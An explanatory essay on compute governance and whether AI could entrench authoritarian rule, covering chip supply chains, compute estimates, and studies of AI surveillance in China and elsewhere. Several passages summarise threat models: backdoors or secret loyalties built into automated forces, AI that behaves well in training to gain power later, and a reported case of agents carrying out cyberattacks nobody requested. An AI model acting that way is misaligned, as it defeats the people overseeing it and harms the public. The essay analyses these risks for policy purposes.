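# AI-enabled authoritarian rule and the monitoring of computing power: could the United States, China and Russia accept it?

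## Computing power and why it can be monitored

Governments can steer artificial intelligence (AI) by tracking, allocating or restricting AI chips, the specialised processors on which advanced AI depends. This is called compute governance, after the field's word for computing power. So far governments have used it mostly for industrial and defence reasons.

Controlling AI chips might also keep autocrats from using AI to secure their rule. Autocrats have always needed soldiers who will fire, police who will arrest, and officials who will keep the files. If AI systems took over enough of that work, a ruler could stop worrying about whether those people would cooperate, and such governments might no longer fall in the usual ways. But the systems would still need chips, and very few factories can make the best ones. It is unclear whether the United States, China and Russia would accept such control,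 since they are rivals and China and Russia are themselves authoritarian.

### Chips, training and inference

An AI chip performs enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once. Nvidia's H100, an American chip commonly used as a reference for comparing others, performs about a million billion (10^15) operations a second. Companies install such chips by the thousand in data centres, buildings with the electricity, cooling and fast cabling that let many chips work on one problem.

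The chips are used for training and inference. To train a model, a program processes vast amounts of text or images and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model's predictions improve. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or take actions. One training run uses far more compute than one answer, but popular models give so many answers that inference already took up most AI compute by early 2024, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). A government that used AI to read its citizens' messages would run inference every day on a model that had been trained once.

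Engineers size a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, each of which they call a FLOP. The length of the run is then a matter of division:

$$\text{training time} = \frac{\text{total operations}}{\text{number of chips} \times \text{operations per second per chip} \times \text{share of capacity used}}$$

The last term is included because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. For example, 10,000 H100s with 40% of capacity in use deliver 4 × 10^18 useful operations a second, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days. At the same rate of use, 100,000 chips would finish in 29 days and 1,000 chips would need almost eight years. Few developers would wait that long for a model that rivals would already have overtaken, so in practice large training runs need large numbers of chips.

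The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate an upper limit on how much computation a country could have used for training from the number of chips it has. For example, 10,000 H100s running at full speed for a year can perform at most about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Inference is limited in a similar way, since each answer requires computation and a fixed stock of chips can produce only so many answers a day.

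The United States has already based a reporting rule on this arithmetic. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. It also covered any cluster (a linked group of chips in one data centre) with a capacity above 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. When Sastry and colleagues wrote in February 2024, no publicly known model had been trained with 10^26 operations.

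Chips differ so much in speed that analysts count them in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that the conversion divides a chip's peak operations per second, at the low numerical precision common in AI work, by the H100's. The unit is convenient but omits things that matter a good deal for inference, notably memory and the speed at which chips exchange data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports on its data page *AI chips* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. So a treaty that counted only H100-equivalents could miss a large part of a country's capacity to run models once they are trained.

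### What makes compute governable

AI needs data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips. Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from universities, think tanks and industry, argue for focusing on chips because they are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and many people can use them at once. They base their case on four properties.

Compute is detectable because advanced training takes thousands of chips in one place and a great deal of electricity. A data-centre operator can also learn something about the work without reading anyone's files. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, notes that clusters serving customers exchange internet traffic constantly, while training clusters usually read data stored on site.

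Computing power is excludable, meaning that a supplier or government can keep chips from a particular buyer. Nobody can withhold a model in this way once its parameters are on the internet.

Computing power can also be measured, because chips can be counted and their speed is known. But it shows only the effort put into a model, which is a rough guide to its ability. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, through careful selection of its training data.

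The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain, in which a few firms control steps that nobody else can yet perform as well.

All four hold best for very large quantities of computing power. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing unregulated, and Heim and colleagues note that AlphaFold 2, which surpassed humans at predicting protein shapes, took under 10^23 operations to train. A rule aimed at the 10^26 range would not have covered it.

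Sastry and colleagues group the ways governments could use computing power to govern AI under visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility is knowing who develops and runs large AI systems. Governments could get it by requiring cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to identify their biggest customers, or by keeping an international register of AI chips. Allocation is deciding who gets computing power. Governments could subsidise universities, refuse export licences, or hold a public reserve of chips and release them faster or slower to change the pace of progress. Enforcement is stopping or punishing breaches of the rules. Under one proposal, manufacturers would design chips that connect at high speed only to a small number of others, so that nobody could assemble them into a giant training cluster. Under another, several parties would each hold a cryptographic share of a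 "start switch", so that a risky training run could begin only if enough of them agreed.

No chips with the networking limit existed when the paper came out. Heim and colleagues say that many of the mechanisms had been studied only superficially, and they warn that compute governance can itself entrench authoritarian regimes.

### Who makes the chips

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, from raw materials to finished services. The leverage comes from a few of those elements.

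Nvidia designs the chips behind more than 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI. Google and Amazon supply much of the remainder with their own designs. These companies outsource manufacturing, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip. To do so, it needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuit patterns using very short-wavelength light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. AI chips also need stacks of very fast memory, supplied mainly by two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung. *AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization*, an unsigned web page, puts their shares at roughly 60% and 22%.

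China has a parallel supply chain, in which Huawei designs the chips and SMIC makes them. Export controls on chip-making equipment have held SMIC at an older generation of manufacturing, known as 7 nanometres, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. Even on generous assumptions about Huawei's output, CFR expected it to produce about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for the year is just under that.

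For now, the firms at the narrow points of the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, and none are in China or Russia. It is less certain how much control this gives their governments. Liu and Turobov caution that the location of a firm's headquarters or factory doesn't establish that the government there controls what the firm does, and a state that wanted to use the whole chain would need several others to cooperate.

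### Who holds the compute

The best public estimates come from customs records. Almost all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into a working unit, so analysts can track the shipments from there. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported from these records in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. The American lead is widening. The Taiwanese journalist 何映辰 (2026) reported from the same data, in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, that the United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. China's share is about 18% by number of chips, nearly double its share by performance, because so many of its chips are slower.

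Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, which would give the United States about 12 million. The Chinese figure is less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of everything China had. That implies a Chinese total near 2 million. If only the smuggling estimate is in doubt, the total could be between about 1.6 and 2.9 million, or 9% to 17% of Stanford HAI's world figure. The Federal Reserve (2026), the American central bank, treats data on individual Chinese clusters as lower bounds, because coverage is thin and China discloses little. Outsiders can evidently estimate a country's holdings roughly, but they could easily be wrong by half a million H100-equivalents or more.

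Russia's share is even harder to estimate. Epoch AI's headline figures leave about 18% for all countries other than the United States and China, including Europe, Japan, India and the Gulf states, so Russia's part is probably very small. To Vima's *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy* describes Russia as deeply dependent on China because of sanctions, with China and Hong Kong supplying 22% of its imports of graphics processors and other advanced parts in 2021 and 92% in the latest year covered. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), another American think tank, argues that a Russia-based firm could not win a large contract to supply AI computing, because of sanctions and because no global company wants Russian agencies looking at its clients' data.

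The analyst Kirill Chernovol gives a more flattering picture of Russia in *The U.S. and China have formed a duopoly* (2026), from Moscow's Gaidar Institute. He claims that Russia equals Singapore and Japan in the number of AI clusters run by national cloud providers. This count ignores the size of the clusters, so Russia's total computing power could still be small. But even a small total can matter for particular purposes. Miller, in *In the global AI boom, Russia is conspicuously absent*, calls the country a bit player in AI and adds that it has smuggled in thousands of chips for its drones.

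Private companies own most of the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. An American promise about chips would therefore largely concern what these companies do. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At a steady growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, roughly 60% of all the AI compute ever sold was sold within the past year. A register of new chips alone would cover most of the world's compute within about a year, provided that growth continued and new chips did not escape registration.

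### Who would do the monitoring, and for what

"Monitoring compute" can mean very different things for the states involved. In its mildest form, each government keeps a register of the chips on its own territory, as the 2023 American executive order partly required. Rivals then learn only what that government chooses to tell them.

Two states could instead declare their chips to each other and send inspectors or instruments to check the declarations. According to Epoch AI's figures, an agreement between the United States and China alone would cover more than four-fifths of the compute acquired since 2022. It would not bind Russia, which could still buy or host any chips it could get.

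An international agency could cover all three. It would hold a common register, inspect data centres under one set of rules, and report breaches to its members, who would then have to decide how to respond. Under the strongest arrangement, a single body would own the most powerful chips or hold a switch that could halt them. Sastry and colleagues discuss a milder version, a shared start switch, which divides the decision among several parties. Heim and colleagues compare this switch to the permissive action links that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

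With each step along this range a government has to reveal more, and at the far end it also gives up the final say over its own machines. Monitoring becomes centralised when governments no longer check only themselves but are also overseen by one body, or by states acting jointly under common rules.

Discussions of chip control often confuse two aims that differ in whom they limit. One is denial, which keeps advanced chips and chip-making tools out of a rival's hands while one's own side builds as much as it likes. The AI company Anthropic, for example, describes two scenarios for 2028. In the one it favours, democracies hold a commanding lead because American policymakers have tightened controls on the compute available to Chinese laboratories. The other aim is to put every state, including the United States, under the same limits.

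Denial relies on excludability and the concentrated supply chain. It needs the cooperation of the supplying countries but not the target's consent. Equal limits rely much more on detecting and counting chips, and they fail unless the target government agrees to declare its chips and let others inspect them. Successful denial leaves an autocrat with less computing power than the democracies have, while an equal limit leaves the autocrat with the same allowance as everyone else. That allowance might be enough to police a population, but the limit would also bind an American president with authoritarian ambitions.

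Restricting a rival's access to chips can make those it has harder to count later, because the rival may turn to smuggling or to decoupling, the building of a separate supply chain. Sastry and colleagues list both among the responses that compute controls provoke. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025 had arrived in breach of American rules. An honest Chinese declaration under a joint regime would show Washington which chips had evaded its export controls.

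## The argument that AI could make authoritarian rule last, and the evidence

Authoritarian governments usually fall because officers stage a coup, senior allies defect, police refuse to clear mass protests, a ruler dies without a capable heir, the economy fails, or a foreign army wins. Several writers on AI argue that the technology could weaken all of these threats, perhaps so much that none of them could bring down a government, a condition called entrenchment.

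Much of the argument began with totalitarianism, the kind of autocracy in which the state demands complete obedience from everyone. In a post on the blog Econlib (2005) previewing a chapter on the subject for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the economist Bryan Caplan noted that the main totalitarian regimes didn't last very long. Hitler's survived less than thirteen years, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes are bound to be short-lived or whether these ones just happened to be. If they never last, they are a disaster for the people under them but not a danger to the distant future, whereas if these regimes failed through bad luck, a later ruler could learn from their failures.

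The overview *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, attributes the collapse of past totalitarian regimes to outside competition, internal resistance and failed successions, and argues that AI could help a ruler with each. The Kim family has already ruled North Korea for more than 76 years without advanced AI, so the claim is that AI could make long rule easier and more common, and in the extreme case permanent.

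### People who can refuse

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners seized power in Moscow and lost it within three days, partly because an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. A refusal doesn't always stop an attack. In 1989 the general commanding China's 38th Group Army refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing, and the government found another commander and sent the troops in anyway. But a ruler can't know beforehand how many people will refuse, and has to pay, flatter or frighten many people to keep that number low.

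MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, centre their account on a dictator's dependence on the supporters who run the state. These supporters can abandon or overthrow a leader who disappoints them, but they would lose that power if obedient AI systems did their work. The paper's example is a police force and army of drones and robots built to be totally loyal.

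Partial automation could be enough to remove the check on a ruler that comes from people refusing orders. Suppose that controlling a capital during a crisis takes 50,000 armed people, and that the ruler can count on only 5,000 of them to shoot. If machines let 5,000 people do the work of 50,000, the ruler no longer needs the rest. The same applies to the officials who read informers' reports, decide whom to arrest and keep the files.

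Replacing soldiers with automated forces would make an ordinary coup harder, because officers would have no troops to lead against the government. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that someone could instead take over an automated force through a cyberattack, a backdoor, or instructions that an insider had hidden in the software. Mutiny in a human army spreads from unit to unit, which gives a government some time to react, whereas a compromised software update could reach every unit at once. Automation therefore replaces many small risks of disloyalty with a few large ones, and whether that benefits a ruler depends on how well engineers can secure the system.

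Ministers, generals and business leaders who want to defect usually need to find one another before they can act together. A government that could read their messages, follow their movements and test them for lies might catch a plot while only two people knew of it. Reliable lie detection doesn't exist yet, though MacAskill and Moorhouse note that researchers are testing AI for it. Even imperfect monitoring could make a conspirator hesitate to approach the next person.

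Mass protest has the same weakness on a larger scale. People join partly because they expect others to, so a government that identifies the organisers early, or convinces everyone that it will, may never face a crowd. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described four AI tools that could help an autocrat: fully autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda, and strategic advice. A government could use surveillance and propaganda to keep people from mobilising, and autonomous weapons against those who mobilise anyway. It could use strategic advice against both domestic and foreign rivals.

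### Heirs, money and foreign armies

Caplan thought succession was the main obstacle to lasting totalitarian rule. To last, he argued, a totalitarian state must raise future leaders who still believe in it. But while freer countries exist, it must also let those leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what they learn tends to undermine their belief. An older summary by 80,000 Hours gives Khrushchev's reversal of Stalin's policies as an example, and says that in Caplan's view, news of how much better people lived elsewhere drove such softening. Caplan concluded in 2005 that the great technological danger was anything that solved the succession problem.

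AI might solve the problem of succession by removing the need for an heir. A ruler could direct an AI system to keep pursuing certain goals and give it control of the army, the surveillance network and the state's computers. The system would not age, and engineers could copy it to new machines when the old ones wore out. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a regime could save a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keep staffing its bureaucracy with copies of it.

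The fullest treatment of this idea is *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They argue that an institution run by AI of at least human ability could in principle pursue the same goals for millions of years if nobody stronger interfered. Part of their case is that digital information, unlike a political tradition, survives copying intact. For example, an operator can keep three copies of a file and restore any damaged part by majority vote. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error in a given place between checks, the chance that at least two copies fail there is

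$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 3 \times 10^{-12}$$

or about three in a trillion. More copies would make it lower still.

However, keeping an AI's file intact is easier than making the first copy loyal and ensuring that it keeps interpreting its instructions as the ruler would have wished in situations nobody foresaw. The ruler must also be willing to give real power, perhaps while still alive, to an AI that no successor could overrule. Autocrats have often been reluctant to name even a human heir, fearing that the heir would seize power early.

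Economic failure hurts a government because the government can no longer pay its supporters, and because workers and firms can withhold what it needs. If AI did most of the work, a government that owned the machines could collect its income much as an oil state does, without needing a skilled or contented population. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that once machines could build more machines, authoritarian countries might grow faster than democracies, because their governments can force a higher rate of saving and ignore environmental rules.

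Foreign defeat ended the rule of the Nazis, Mussolini, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge. 80,000 Hours imagines a totalitarian state avoiding this danger by gaining a large enough lead in AI to conquer its rivals or threaten them into submission. A government that wanted only to stay in power at home could manage with much less. China and Russia have nuclear weapons, so neither faces much risk of an invasion to change its government, whatever happens in AI.

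### Seizing power in a democracy

The same mechanism could turn a democracy into an autocracy. An elected president who wants to ignore a lost election needs soldiers, police and civil servants to go along with it, and in an established democracy many of them would refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a small group might use AI to take power without such people's cooperation. Leaders could deploy AI systems loyal to them personally rather than to the law. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that the government or army later adopts. Or a few people, perhaps within one AI company, could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan and carry out a takeover.

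People who hold no office could also attempt such a coup. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention the companies that build military systems, and suggest that a firm with the most advanced technology could even create a new automated force if machines were producing machines very quickly. That would depend on an "intelligence explosion", their term for the rapid progress that would follow once AI took over most research. A self-coup, in which a sitting leader takes unlawful powers, could happen without one, as long as enough of the army and civil service were automated before anyone settled whose orders the systems should reject.

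Entrenchment is therefore a danger in the United States as well as in China and Russia. An American president who tried to entrench their rule would have to overcome courts, state governments and a free press, whereas the Chinese and Russian governments have already subdued most such checks and would use AI to stay in power.

### Multiplying the steps

80,000 Hours puts a number on the extreme outcome, a totalitarian regime that lasts for many thousands of years or for ever. It estimates a 25% chance over roughly the next century that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that some leader or group then tries it, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the chance of the whole is their product:

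$$0.25 \times 0.25 \times 0.05 = 0.0031$$

That is about 0.3%, or roughly 1 in 330 after rounding. The author was a little more dismissive in a newsletter, 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024), putting the chance at "much less than 1%". The overview calls the inputs very uncertain and invites readers to try their own. Small disagreements at each step become large ones in the product:

| | Technology allows it | Someone tries | The attempt succeeds | All three |
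|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every estimate halved | 12.5% | 12.5% | 2.5% | 0.04%, or 1 in 2,560 |
| 80,000 Hours | 25% | 25% | 5% | 0.3%, or 1 in 320 |
| Every estimate doubled | 50% | 50% | 10% | 2.5%, or 1 in 40 |

Two careful people could easily differ by a factor of two on each of these questions. The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of four at every step, so their final answers are 64 times apart. David Althaus, who has written about the risks from malevolent leaders, quoted the same overview's estimate as about 1 in 30,000, presumably from another version. His own estimate was considerably higher, but it was for a broader outcome, in which a totalitarian regime controls a sizeable part of humanity's future.

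Caplan gave a 5% chance to a different event, that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He repeated the estimate on Econlib (2008). It depends heavily on the number of independent countries, falling to 0.1% if that number does not shrink over that period and rising to 25% if only one country is left.

These numbers are a poor guide to how likely AI is to keep the present kind of government in power in China or Russia for a century longer than it would otherwise have lasted. The 5% estimate is for a successful attempt, which includes gaining a decisive advantage over every rival. A government that only wants to rule one country doesn't need that advantage, and 80,000 Hours lists the permanent loss of a single large country as a separate path. This must be more likely than world domination, but nobody has estimated its probability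 with much care.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence that AI already helps an authoritarian government comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The paper examines whether local police in China buy facial recognition in response to unrest, and whether using it then reduces unrest.

The data on unrest cover 9,267 events between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports around the world. The events include protests, public demands and threats such as boycotts. The data on AI come from a search of 2,997,105 government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 facial-recognition firms. The search found 28,023 contracts that concerned public security. In one of these contracts, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

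When unrest in a prefecture (an area between a province and a county) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. A standard deviation measures how much something typically varies. Purchases were only slightly higher than usual before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

But some other change, such as a local boom, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather to identify unrest that had arisen partly by chance. They gave a statistical procedure 18 weather measurements, including rain, thunder and visibility, and it selected the combinations that best predicted unrest, especially on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. The unrest they could attribute to weather had a larger effect on purchases, between 0.35 and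 0.38 standard deviations. This estimate varies with how the procedure happens to split the data, and the median over 100 splits was 0.24, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction, which seems secure.

To see whether the technology worked, they couldn't simply compare places with more and less of it, since the police buy it where they expect trouble. They asked instead whether protest weather produced less protest in places where the police already had more AI. In their simplest version the answer is

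$$\text{effect of protest weather on unrest} = 0.92 - 0.23 \times A$$

where A is the stock of police AI contracts, in standard deviations above the average. A prefecture with an average stock gets the full 0.92. One with a stock a standard deviation higher gets 0.69, a reduction of a quarter. This result only just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and passes it when the authors control for local income, population and government revenue together.

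The reduction was larger where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, from 0.91 to 0.34. Cameras alone made no difference. Facial recognition bought by banks, hospitals and schools made none either, which suggests that the result isn't just a sign of well-run or technically advanced local governments. There was also no sign that past unrest or ambitious local officials explained it.

They also found that a year after buying the technology, police departments hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new ones worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is relevant to refusal because it is a modest version of the change that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, with software taking over some of the work of people on the street. The officers who remained could still have refused an order.

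Repression also helped the suppliers. Two years after a firm won its first police contract in a restive area, it had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. Many of the additional products were for commercial customers. Hardly any of these firms exported, but those with such police contracts were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start than firms that had won other government contracts in the same sort of area. Beraja and colleagues describe a cycle in which spending on repression improves AI and better AI makes repression more effective, and they worry that exports will spread it to other autocracies.

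This evidence has limits. The prefectures did not acquire their AI at random, so something the authors did not measure could explain part of the effect. News reports miss some unrest, although the authors argue that Chinese censors have generally left local incidents alone, and they find similar results for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest. Protests that depend on the weather may also be the easiest to discourage, and people aggrieved enough to protest in a thunderstorm might be much harder to deter. The authors say they don't think AI is the main reason for China's political stability, at least so far.

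### Six systems in democracies and autocracies

Democracies use some of the same tools. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems in six countries, using public sources such as procurement notices, audits, leaked screenshots and journalists' investigations. They followed each system through ten stages, from the first idea to its current state, and looked for features that helped the authorities coerce people or avoid accountability.

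| System | Where and for what | What the authors report |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States, reading licence plates | Police often gave reasons for searches that were too vague to audit |
| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom, finding suspects | Officers had wide freedom to decide what use was proportionate |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam, detecting welfare fraud | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, and the city scrapped it |
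| Lavender | Gaza, selecting targets for the Israeli military | Analysts reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, policing | It combined personal data on Uyghurs and flagged people for detention |
| Sfera | Moscow, paying metro fares by face | Police had used it to detain 141 people over protests by 2022 |

Sania and colleagues found that the harmful features mostly did not differ sharply between democracies and autocracies, though they had expected them to. Police in both used databases that other parts of government had built for ordinary administration, and safeguards often existed only on paper. The Moscow authorities introduced Sfera as a convenience for passengers. People who had attended protests later said police had arrested them before big public holidays, when no new protest had begun.

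Lavender shows that people can stay in the chain of command and still provide very little oversight. The Israeli military says that analysts verify whether each target meets its criteria. But according to the investigations that Sania and colleagues cite, analysts under pressure to meet performance standards checked little more than whether the target was a man. A government may not need to replace officials who could refuse if it can get them to approve a machine's suggestions without thinking.

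In Xinjiang, the authorities used advanced methods to collect data from cameras, phones, medical records and utility bills, but the platform that received the data applied simple rules to pick out suspects for detention. The system didn't have to be accurate to be useful for mass detention.

SlimmeCheck is the only one of the six that a government is known to have withdrawn because of its flaws. City officials published the results of their trial and dropped the system after audits found bias. This was possible because outsiders could examine the system and hold the officials to account, although the American and British systems have continued to expand under the same kind of government. Sania and colleagues chose cases with worrying features, relied on sources in English, and left the question of what limits such systems to later work. They show how officials use AI to repress people, but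 do not measure how much repression it adds or whether the governments that use it last longer.

The evidence so far is mostly about software that recognises faces and number plates or sorts people by their records. None of the six is a chatbot or a language model, and the contracts that Beraja and colleagues studied end in 2019, before such models were in wide use. The argument for entrenchment relies heavily on systems that could read every message in a country and explain which ones matter, which would take over far more of the work that secret police now do by hand.

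### Why AI might fail a ruler

A government that watches everyone may still struggle to identify its opponents. Suppose that in a city of 10 million people, 10,000 would organise against the government if they could, and a surveillance system catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 9,000 opponents and 99,900 innocent people, so about eleven in twelve suspects would be innocent. A ruler who is willing to arrest innocent people can still use such a system, as Xinjiang shows. But detaining so many people takes a lot of guards, and it will turn some of the innocent into opponents.

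Fear also makes the data less reliable. People who know that software reads their messages will write what they think is safe, and a model trained on those messages will overstate how contented the public is. The central government can learn from protests which local officials are stealing or incompetent. Beraja and colleagues cite an argument by Lorentzen that news coverage of local unrest helps China's central government for this reason. If facial recognition suppresses protests but the grievances remain, the leadership may learn of a problem only when it has become too big to suppress. It could use AI to look for more honest signals in tax receipts or hospital records, for example, but local officials would have strong reasons to falsify those too.

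An autocrat also can't be sure that the AI itself will be loyal. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that there is no widely accepted method for ensuring that very capable AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and that such systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later. Autocrats have this problem as much as anyone, and perhaps more, since engineers who fear the ruler may hide bad test results. The legal scholar Veitch argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that autonomous AI is growing beyond the reach of any legal order, and that authoritarian states are as vulnerable to this as democracies.

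Veitch is mainly concerned with whether anyone can hold AI accountable under the law. A dictator only needs the system to obey in the situations that matter. Current systems may be good enough for sorting photographs of protesters, where a mistake does the ruler no harm. Mistakes would matter much more in commanding the army, or in running the state after the ruler's death. So the uses of AI that would do the most to make the regime last are also those in which a ruler would have to trust it most. If that trust proved mistaken, the ruler's subjects would not necessarily be freer.

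MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that if AI does most of the work, income will go mainly to the owners of capital and land, and everyone else will find it harder to gain influence by working. Mass unemployment might threaten a government by bringing millions of people with nothing to do and little to lose onto the streets. But they can't strike if nobody needs their labour, and a rich enough state could pay them to stay quiet or use machines to control them. The most dangerous time for a ruler may be the transition, when AI has taken many of the jobs but the army and police still consist of people whose relatives are out of work.

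Opponents of authoritarian rule can use AI too. 80,000 Hours notes that new technology might help people share information and organise. It gives a low estimate for a successful attempt partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. Such resistance is a bigger obstacle to a bid to dominate the world than to a government that only wants to control its own citizens, since other countries have tolerated many such governments.

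### From fewer protests to permanent rule

If a government's risk of falling stays at 2% a year, it lasts 50 years on average and has a 13% chance of surviving for a century. If AI halves the risk to 1%, the chance of surviving a century rises to 37%, which would be a terrible change for the people living under it. Yet the chance of surviving for a thousand years would still be only about 1 in 23,000. To have an even chance of lasting that long, a government would have to cut its yearly risk to about 0.07% and keep it there the whole time.

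Authoritarian governments can fall in several ways, which makes it harder for AI to prolong their rule. Suppose, for illustration, that mass protest accounts for a quarter of the 2% annual risk of falling, and that AI reduces the danger from protest by a quarter, as in the simplest of Beraja and colleagues' results. The total risk then drops from 2% to 1.875%, and the average government lasts 53 years instead of 50. Even if AI eliminated protest entirely, the average would rise only to 67 years, because the risks from coups, quarrels among leaders, successions and wars would remain.

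The risks are linked, although the sum treats them as separate. Generals and ministers often turn on a ruler when they see crowds that the police can't control, so fewer protests might also mean fewer coups. But a ruler who no longer hears complaints could make worse mistakes, which might make coups more likely. Beraja and colleagues' data can't settle this, because they cover local unrest over a few years under a government that was never close to falling. Xi Jinping led that government throughout, so the data include no succession.

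## The case for keeping advanced chips out of authoritarian states

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so denying access is the only kind of chip control with several years of results to judge. Its most prominent advocates work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and they defend it partly as a protection against entrenched authoritarian rule. One reason given in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, is that AI could replace the human enforcers autocrats depend on.

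Anthropic also has money at stake because its models compete with Chinese open-weight ones, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in comments reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). That is a reason to compare the company's figures with those from other sources, which broadly agree with them on Chinese chip production and the gap in computing power.

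### Why chips, and what a lead is for

Anthropic grants that Chinese laboratories have world-class researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but says they lack compute and the revenue to pay for it. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips, so Anthropic expects an advantage in chips to grow into an advantage in algorithms, especially as AI models do more of the research. Amodei said in an interview with ChinaTalk that whether Chinese companies keep making models near the frontier depends on how many chips they can get.

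Amodei thinks a lead in AI matters mainly because he expects AI to become the chief source of military and economic power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he imagines a data centre holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million assigned to military strategy and another 10 million to making drones. A country three years behind might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

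Anthropic's paper sets a more modest target, a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Washington and its allies might secure it if they stop smuggling, close off access to chips rented abroad and prevent the copying of American models. The company thinks such a lead would help with safety, because firms in a close race are more likely to release models without enough testing, and governments are less willing to regulate them. It would also give Washington more to bargain with in seeking Beijing's cooperation.

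Withholding chips doesn't require any autocrat's consent. Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies whose members share chips and chip-making equipment freely and withhold them from adversaries. Other countries could join once they met its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. He would like the whole world to join eventually, but thinks that even if it didn't, the coalition would put democracies in the best position to "contain and outcompete" repressive governments. The plan does need the cooperation of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whose companies would lose sales.

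Even if it worked, withholding chips on this scale would delay an autocrat's access to AI by only a year or two. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, China matches the American models of 2028 in 2029 or 2030. At the illustrative 2% yearly risk of falling used earlier, a government would have about a 4% chance of falling during a two-year delay. Anthropic also concedes that China could make up for weaker models by deploying them faster, including in its security services. The case for withholding chips therefore depends heavily on what democracies would do with the extra time.

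### Slowing down without losing the lead

In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. The plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

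Amodei tied slowing down to staying ahead. As Bauschard (2026) summarises it in *The Race to What?*, democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead Chinese projects. A country that is six months ahead can take at most six months for extra safety work before its rival draws level, while one that is 24 months ahead can take up to 24. The same essay therefore asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chip-making equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres.

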